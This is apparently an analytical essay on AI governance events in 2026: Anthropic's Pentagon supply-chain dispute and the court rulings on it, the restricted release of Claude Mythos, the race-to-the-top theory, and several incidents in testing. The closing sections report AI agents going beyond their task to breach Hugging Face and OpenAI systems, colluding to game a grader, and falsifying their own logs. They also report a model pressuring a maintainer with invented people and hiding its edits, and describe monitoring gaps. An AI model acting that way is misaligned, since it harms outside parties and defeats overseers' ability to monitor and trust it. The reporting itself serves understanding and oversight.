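| Where Anthropic had to sue | Federal district court | The federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Set aside, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

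CGTN (2026) reported that the second law could also extend the exclusion to civilian agencies after a review.

Neither law let Hegseth forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on matters unrelated to the military. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its Pentagon-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The agreement it stood to lose was worth at most about $100 million a year, so even a $2 billion loss would have been at least twenty times its annual value.

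The actual losses were probably much smaller. On March 26, the California court suspended the measures challenged there, and government lawyers later pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. But more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the measures, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

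### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The Pentagon's whole written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that the company might disable Claude or alter how the model behaved during a military operation.

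In court, the government stopped relying on that warning. Nobody rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company.

Judge Lin thought the government's own behavior made even that hard to believe. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract and written that "we are very close here". Officials were also discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, in sensitive work. She found that Anthropic had not had a fair chance to respond beforehand and did not meet the law's definition of a risk. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from someone else.

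### The appeals court ruling

The other case went to three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington, who declined in April to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

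In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. They held that § 4713 applied even if Anthropic had no bad motive, because it covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those refusals had sometimes stopped government users. The judges considered what Anthropic does, "not why Anthropic does it", according to a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

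Anthropic has no remote off switch for Claude, but this did not change the majority's minds, because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic shapes each one in training. The majority also cited a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about it, and press reports linked the question to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

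The two courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Lin's account fits the evidence better, because Michael listed the company's behavior in the press among his reasons and Hegseth publicly accused it of "arrogance". In the majority's favor, Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the dispute began over the contract. The Washington ruling doesn't depend entirely on motive, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

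Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive and subversive, like the sabotage listed beside it in the law, and should not cover a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA similarly objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the definition of a supply-chain risk and left contractors unsure of their legal position.

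On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the § 4713 designation stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

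### What OpenAI and other rivals did

On the night of February 27, hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified network. Sam Altman said the agreement included the same two principles: human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

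The contract language that OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* nevertheless allows the Pentagon to use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI relies more on technical control. The models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates, including classifiers it can update to check that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic's contract had stricter terms, but the company had no way to check whether the Pentagon was following them. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

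OpenAI's arrangement gives it more ongoing control over a working system than Anthropic had. If Anthropic's ability to shape Claude was a security risk, OpenAI's classifiers seem to be one too. The obvious difference is that OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording. If OpenAI's classifiers blocked a lawful use that the Pentagon wanted, the September ruling would give the Pentagon a strong argument for designating OpenAI as well.

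By September, the Pentagon was starting to use other frontier models tuned for military work and expected to have all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

Competitors offered Anthropic some support. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic and asked it to offer every AI company the terms OpenAI had received. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief for Anthropic in Washington, and four technology trade associations filed another. Former military leaders, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians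 also filed briefs for Anthropic. No competing frontier developer filed one in its own name. The government's only outside supporter in the case was Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

### Who should decide

The government mainly argues that elected officials and their appointees should decide which lawful things the military does. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Anthropic's board. If one supplier may forbid a lawful use because of its values, another with very different values may do the same. Commanders also need to know in advance that a tool will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception, which no military could depend on in a crisis.

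The Pentagon said it wanted neither of the disputed uses. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, pointed out that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and said the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The two sides might still disagree about what counts as surveillance or as an autonomous weapon, as Fortune (2026) suggested, which could explain why they fought so hard. A written limit would have given Anthropic a say in borderline cases, while the "all lawful uses" wording leaves them to the government's lawyers.

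Amodei accepted much of the government's argument. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. But he argued that a company may refuse to sell a product for uses it considers wrong or thinks the product can't handle safely.

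The government's argument is a good reason to stop buying Claude. It also partly supports keeping Claude out of contractors' military systems, since the Pentagon would otherwise still depend on Anthropic indirectly. But it doesn't justify telling those contractors to stop using Claude for unrelated work, or calling an American company a security threat because it disagreed about a contract.

### Influence without a contract

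Anthropic's refusal shifted business to suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's wording, but it may also have raised standards a little. OpenAI had to explain its deal to employees who sympathized with Anthropic and to a public that had just heard why Anthropic refused, so it published its red lines and part of the contract. Outsiders can't check how well those limits work on a classified network, and OpenAI might have asked for them anyway.

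Anthropic would have had more influence if its competitors had also insisted on written limits, because the Pentagon would then have had no other supplier to turn to. When several suppliers are capable, one company's refusal mostly determines which of them gets the work. Anthropic had cited the same problem as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, but here it held firm. It could do so because losing the contract would have done it little harm compared with slowing its research, although it may not have expected such a severe penalty. The dispute did not end its dealings with the administration, and it later signed the White House Accord on AI.

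The dispute is limited evidence about the minefield picture because it concerned what people may do with AI, not AI systems pursuing their own aims. An official can want an unrestricted Claude and still take misalignment seriously. The closest link is Amodei's argument about reliability, since a weapon that misjudges its target is dangerous whatever its operators intended. Officials also complained that they couldn't see inside Claude, which is close to Karnofsky's worry about ambiguity. But they applied this complaint only to Anthropic, and replaced Claude with other models that they can't see inside either.

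The case is better evidence of how much power a government has over a cautious company. Karnofsky hoped governments would use such power to stop dangerous projects, but the Pentagon used it against a company that wanted to limit its own product. The September ruling could also affect precautions against misalignment. If Anthropic found signs of misalignment in a model the military was using, it might release an update that refused more tasks. That would deny the Pentagon functions it wanted, and under the majority's reading a good motive would be no defense.

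## Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos

While it was fighting the Pentagon over how customers could use Claude, Anthropic also decided to restrict access to its newest model. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview but would not sell it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave it to organizations that maintain important software so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

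Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview combined two of Karnofsky's hopes from 2022, selective sharing and defensive deployment. But he had imagined releasing a defensive system once it was safe, whereas Anthropic used the model for defense while it still considered general release too dangerous.

### What the model could do

Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos was much better than earlier models at both finding flaws in software and building exploits for them. In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, almost always without human guidance. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model's hacking skill came from its general ability in programming and reasoning, so any company that built a better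 programming model could expect it to gain similar skill.

Britain's AISI tested the model independently and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and finished a second simulation that no earlier model had (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how it would do against a well-defended target.

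Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploit building, into a single scale. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on that scale, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

The evidence that Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws is weaker. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, received five reports from the model, and only one described a real vulnerability, of low severity. The startup AISLE said small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded at 21 major organizations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations were also searching much harder, partly with Anthropic's money, and older models might have found many of the same flaws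 on the same budget.

The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and rejected the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He may be right about finding flaws, but the tests leave little doubt that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting them, and that skill makes a model more dangerous to release.

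### Who received it first

The eleven launch partners were three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four companies best known for hardware (Nvidia, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and in early June it invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. They were to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage practice attacks on their own networks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

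Anthropic was sharing its most capable model with Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI. It had little choice if it wanted to protect the software most people use.

Anthropic said it was acting quickly because others would soon have the same abilities and might be less careful with them. In late May it added that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model.

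### General access, twice

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests on risky subjects such as hacking. Anthropic set the filter for these requests cautiously, so it also caught some harmless ones, but it affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Vetted defenders received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed. The public could therefore use most of the model's abilities, but not the ones that had worried Anthropic in April, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026) described the release that way.

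Fable 5 had been on sale for only about four days when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend it by June 13. The company disputed the security concerns behind the order (Montti, 2026, *Government Order Shuts Down Fable 5 Despite Anthropic's Objections*). The Commerce Department later lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with regulators and added a classifier to block attempts to build exploits, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

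Less than two weeks before the suspension, President Trump had signed an order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. His administration could still use export law to take one off the market within days. Karnofsky had hoped governments would be able to stop a release they thought dangerous, and in this case one did, although the developer had already held the model back for months.

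### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic reported in an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that by May 22 it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the partners' software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

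Anthropic also searched open-source software for flaws itself, but repairs lagged far behind. Anthropic's security researchers wrote that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched at launch. By late May, it had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) and cover flaws of every severity found by Mythos and other Claude models.

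| Open-source findings, November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The security firms confirmed 94% of what they checked, so few of those findings were false alarms. The main bottleneck is the human work of reproducing each flaw, writing a report and designing a repair that doesn't break anything else. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies fixing their own code did much better. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used a weaker public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

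Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on vulnerabilities, found problems in Anthropic's records in late summer (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Claude rated 91.5% of a sample of flaws as serious, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers had also fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity still thought AI tools were very valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

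Known fixes rose by 208 in the roughly two months between Garrity's count and early November. At that rate, the 4,458 reported flaws without a known fix would take about three and a half years to clear. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes and some reports may be wrong. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security and gave more defenders access to Mythos 5, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. But it is still finding flaws much faster than volunteers can fix them.

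### How long the head start lasted

Within weeks, OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI judged close in hacking ability to an early version of Mythos Preview, though well behind the version Anthropic gave its partners. AISI had tested GPT-5.5 by mid-May. The Next Web reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public but limited GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, to vetted defenders in a program called Daybreak.

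The table counts from April 7, although some of Anthropic's partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

| What became available | When | Months after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, somewhat weaker, with safeguards | By mid-May | About 1 |
| Claude Fable 5, with requests about hacking diverted | June 9 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, open-weight, nearly as good as Mythos Preview at exploits | August or September | About 5 |
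| Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, open-weight, level with Mythos 5 | November | About 7 |

The most useful estimate is about five months, because that is when anyone could download a comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and remove its safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach that level. An attacker who could get past the safeguards on GPT-5.5 might have had something almost as good much earlier.

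Five months was long enough for Mozilla, which could fix its own browser and send the update to its users, but much too short for most open-source projects. At about the time GLM-5.3 became public, Anthropic's dashboard showed fixes for fewer than 2% of the possible flaws its models had found in open-source code. Defensive deployment therefore worked where the defenders had engineers to spare. Karnofsky had worried that a defensive system might arrive too late. In this case the model arrived in time, but most of the repairs came too late.

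By December Anthropic no longer had a clear lead in hacking. AISI had built a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards switched off. AISI had not yet published a result for Anthropic's latest models on that test.

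### How a race to the top is supposed to work

Dario Amodei treats the Mythos delay as an example of Anthropic's race to the top, a theory he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some people choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its reports on risk help the public and governments oversee the industry.

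Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because much of it happens out of sight. That also makes it hard to check. When he describes how recruits influence rivals, he calls the practice "X" and doesn't name the companies that changed.

He also admits "a real tension" in the theory. Anthropic has more influence over rivals when it is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy despite many mistakes, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead.

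### Nathan Calvin's criticisms

A few weeks before that essay, Amodei had defended the same record against Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. On October 19, Calvin complained that Anthropic, in responding to criticism of a bill it had drafted for Congress, was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Mowshowitz (2026) listed his nine examples in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

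Anthropic was growing. It was designing its own chips, had signed deals for $500 billion of computing, and was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic said Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks.

Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. It had also written a separate document to cover its legal duties, and that document set no binding rules for its internal use of models.

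The other three concerned its dealings with the government:

- Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude attacked real outsiders mostly reflected a faulty test setup, and later walked this back.
- After a White House agreement on AI safety, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place".
- Its draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

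Amodei replied on October 21 that the chips, the computing deals and the research spending were ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. He said the new rules gave Anthropic flexibility it needed. He accepted that Anthropic could have dealt with the government better, and took responsibility for that.

He then gave nine examples of his own, all from the past year, that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The company had:

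- supported California's SB 53, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed;
- used biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them;
- delayed Mythos;
- published a policy essay calling for regulation;
- refused the Pentagon's terms;
- supported controls on chip exports;
- turned away companies under Chinese control;
- published long reports on its models;
- given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

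The Mythos delay is the best of these cases for testing his claim, because most of it happened in public. Amodei said Anthropic first had models of this class in February and released none to the public until June. He thought the delay had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He may be overstating the loss a little. Mythos Preview cost Anthropic's partners two and a half times as much per word as Fable 5 did in June, so an earlier public release might have sold less than the later one. But Anthropic kept the most capable model for programming from most customers for at least two months while OpenAI sold GPT-5.5, and few companies would do that just for publicity.

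Mowshowitz thought the choices on Amodei's list had required substantial sacrifices, though he suspected that other considerations had forced several of them. He concluded that even the best available company may not be good enough.

Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic's concern about safety is sincere. But it doesn't show that the race to the top works, because the theory also requires rivals to copy these choices.

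### What rivals copied

| Anthropic's practice | What rivals did | Did Anthropic cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework (2023) | OpenAI published one three months later, and Google DeepMind followed | Partly, since OpenAI credits Anthropic's policy for some of its methods |
| Limiting access to advanced hacking abilities (2026) | OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra, and Z.ai briefly did with GLM-5.3 | Unclear |
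| Letting itself lower safeguards if rivals do (2024) | OpenAI added a similar clause six months later | Unclear |
| Very strict biological filters | Some rivals use the strictness as a selling point against Anthropic | Not copied |
| Written limits on military use | OpenAI published similar principles but accepted "all lawful purposes" | Not copied in full |
| Supporting chip export controls | OpenAI stopped supporting them | Not copied |
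| Reports on the risk from unreleased models | No other frontier company had anything as structured when GovAI reviewed them | Not copied |

Restricted access to hacking abilities is the case most relevant to Mythos. OpenAI and Z.ai both limited access after Anthropic did, which suggests copying, but both also had their own reasons. In February, two months before the Mythos announcement, OpenAI had already begun treating its own models as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its framework required safeguards for such models. Neither company would have wanted people to use its model to attack a hospital, whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic probably made restricted access easier to adopt by showing that large companies would take part and that governments approved. Z.ai's restriction lasted two weeks, compared with Anthropic's four months.

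Rivals have mostly copied practices that take little effort, such as publishing a framework, or that protect them from an obvious scandal. They have been much less willing to copy practices that lose customers. According to Amodei, competitors use Anthropic's biological safeguards against it in their sales pitches. Some customers evidently want a less careful company, contrary to his theory that customers will reward a careful one.

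The first row remains important because California and New York later wrote safety frameworks into law. Governments had also pushed companies to publish them, so recruits, customers and the press were not the only influence. But if Anthropic had not written a framework, governments might have had none to adopt.

### Whether a careful leader speeds up the race

Even if rivals copy some of its good practices, Anthropic could still make the world less safe by giving them a reason to go faster. Whenever it releases a stronger model, competitors learn what is possible and risk losing customers unless they catch up. If each company believes it is the careful one, none has a reason to slow down first.

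The race in hacking ability began before the Mythos announcement. GPT-5.5 was available by mid-May, and OpenAI could not have planned and trained it in the five weeks since. AISI's estimates show that progress had already sped up before the announcement. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

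Rivals' public statements also give the objection only limited support. OpenAI cited China when it asked the White House for fewer rules in 2025, and it hurried some releases because of DeepSeek, which was not known as a careful leader. The people who explained OpenAI's shortened safety tests blamed competition in general. Developers seem to respond to any strong rival, careful or not. This supports Karnofsky's view that the others would have raced without Anthropic, but it also means Anthropic's good intentions don't reduce the pressure it puts on them.

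While Anthropic held Mythos back, its rival OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5, and Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find and exploit flaws. The delay may have slowed followers slightly, because developers can't train on the answers of a model they can't use. About three months after access to Fable 5 returned, Moonshot, which Anthropic had already accused of distilling Claude, released the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5. Nobody has shown that Moonshot used Fable 5's answers, but a public frontier model gives followers that opportunity.

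The objection is stronger when applied to Anthropic's own actions. If Anthropic is buying $500 billion of computing and using Claude to develop the next Claude, it can speed up the field without provoking OpenAI. It also wrote in the Mythos announcement that the new hacking abilities were another reason the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A government could read that warning as a reason to go faster, and concern about America's lead later delayed Trump's order on testing new models.

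Nobody knows how the past six years would have gone without Anthropic, so the balance of benefits and harms remains uncertain. The practices that rivals have adopted, especially filters and restricted access, mostly make it harder for people to misuse AI, but faster progress leaves less time to solve misalignment, which vetting customers can't fix. The race to the top therefore looks better to someone who mainly fears hackers than to someone who shares Karnofsky's fear of what the models themselves might do.

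## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. This was misalignment, Karnofsky's main worry, and it harmed a company other than the agents' developer.

### What OpenAI was testing

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to see what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was an internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never intended to release. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated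 from one another and the internet.

Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and some had large enough budgets to keep trying for days.

### What the agents did

On the night of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help on an internal service that many agents used. Others found it and replied. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. It reports that by July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, using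 the service as a message board. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the group.

The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed a grader would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They set out to fool the grader, and hoped that files at Hugging Face would show how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have scored full marks without the attack by submitting the answers they already had.

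On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. More than 90% of the agents then active on the board joined in, and many recognized that they were exceeding their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning but continued. Another hesitated until a different agent posted an approval it had no authority to give. A few refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't."

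Some agents also practiced falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The ones Wijk and colleagues found were small trials meant to fool the automated grader, not people. But anyone investigating the incident would have to rely on the same records.

Early on July 12 a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

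### How people noticed, and the harm

Hugging Face found the intrusion first and disclosed it on July 16. It suspected an AI agent acting on its own, but learned only the following week that the agent was OpenAI's, according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Meanwhile, the remaining agents had attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI detected them through a security alert on July 19, eight days after they had begun running commands at Hugging Face. It connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and announced the link on July 21.

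The agents reached dozens of Hugging Face servers and took credentials and some private data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets, one database and some source-code repositories among what they reached. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, which many developers download. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data.

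OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4, heavy traffic from agents knocked out the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages, but the people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. The agents were leaving one another messages again within about a day of the restart.

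OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but it did not use them in this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

The outside investigation did not cover those earlier failures. OpenAI set the dates, and the agreed questions left out how training had produced the behavior and how good the safeguards were. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, took no payment and wrote that OpenAI had not removed anything important without saying so. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. Some of the attacking agents had been running on that same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

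### Other tests that reached real people

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement, Britain's AISI discovered that models it was testing had also attacked outsiders. It had deliberately given them internet access to imitate a real attacker's conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

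In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left accounts and instructions online for other agents, and later agents used them. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

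Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs (about 3%). Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on July 30 and later found a fourth, from January 2026. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of the exercise, copied its user data and deleted records.

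In July Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after replaying the Mythos 5 case from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but attacked about as readily, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

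AISI got a similar result when it recreated its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would hurt real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less often. The open connection therefore explains how Claude reached real targets but not why it attacked them.

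Meta also disclosed a case in which a testing error let a model onto the internet, where it exploited a flaw at another company. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but that nobody was monitoring the models in any of them, and said "you just don't test without monitoring."

### Whether the incidents worked as warnings

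The signs inside OpenAI between May and early July had little effect, but the public incident had much more. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". AISI and Anthropic also made changes quickly.

| | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitors now read the reasoning of its stronger models in all training and testing with tools. Staff must pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. Training now rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible. | OpenAI still decides when work may restart. It released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, eight days after publishing its report. |
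| Anthropic | It added live monitors that block dangerous actions, tests modeled on the incidents and stricter rules for testing partners. It gave METR broad access for an investigation. | It kept releasing stronger models, without having found a single root cause. |
| AISI | It paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and could watch runs live. | It still relies on developers' cooperation. |

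AISI's pause lasted about two months, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's training delays that August were also a setback, although Astra's hacking ability was a separate reason for them.

Almost everything in the middle column concerns how the organizations contain and monitor their models, which was a sensible place to start because the incidents had exposed failures there. But the companies kept control over whether and when to continue. The Decoder reported that after OpenAI's first disclosure, METR had proposed that companies routinely log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. METR had already documented dozens of lesser incidents across the major developers. Outside investigators still need a company's permission. In October, AISI offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*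 (2026) to help the industry write standards and said it was not seeking to make them mandatory.

The incidents also contributed to the companies' call that autumn for a slower pace, in which Amodei warned that a more capable group of agents could cause far more harm.

### Whether these hazards resemble mines

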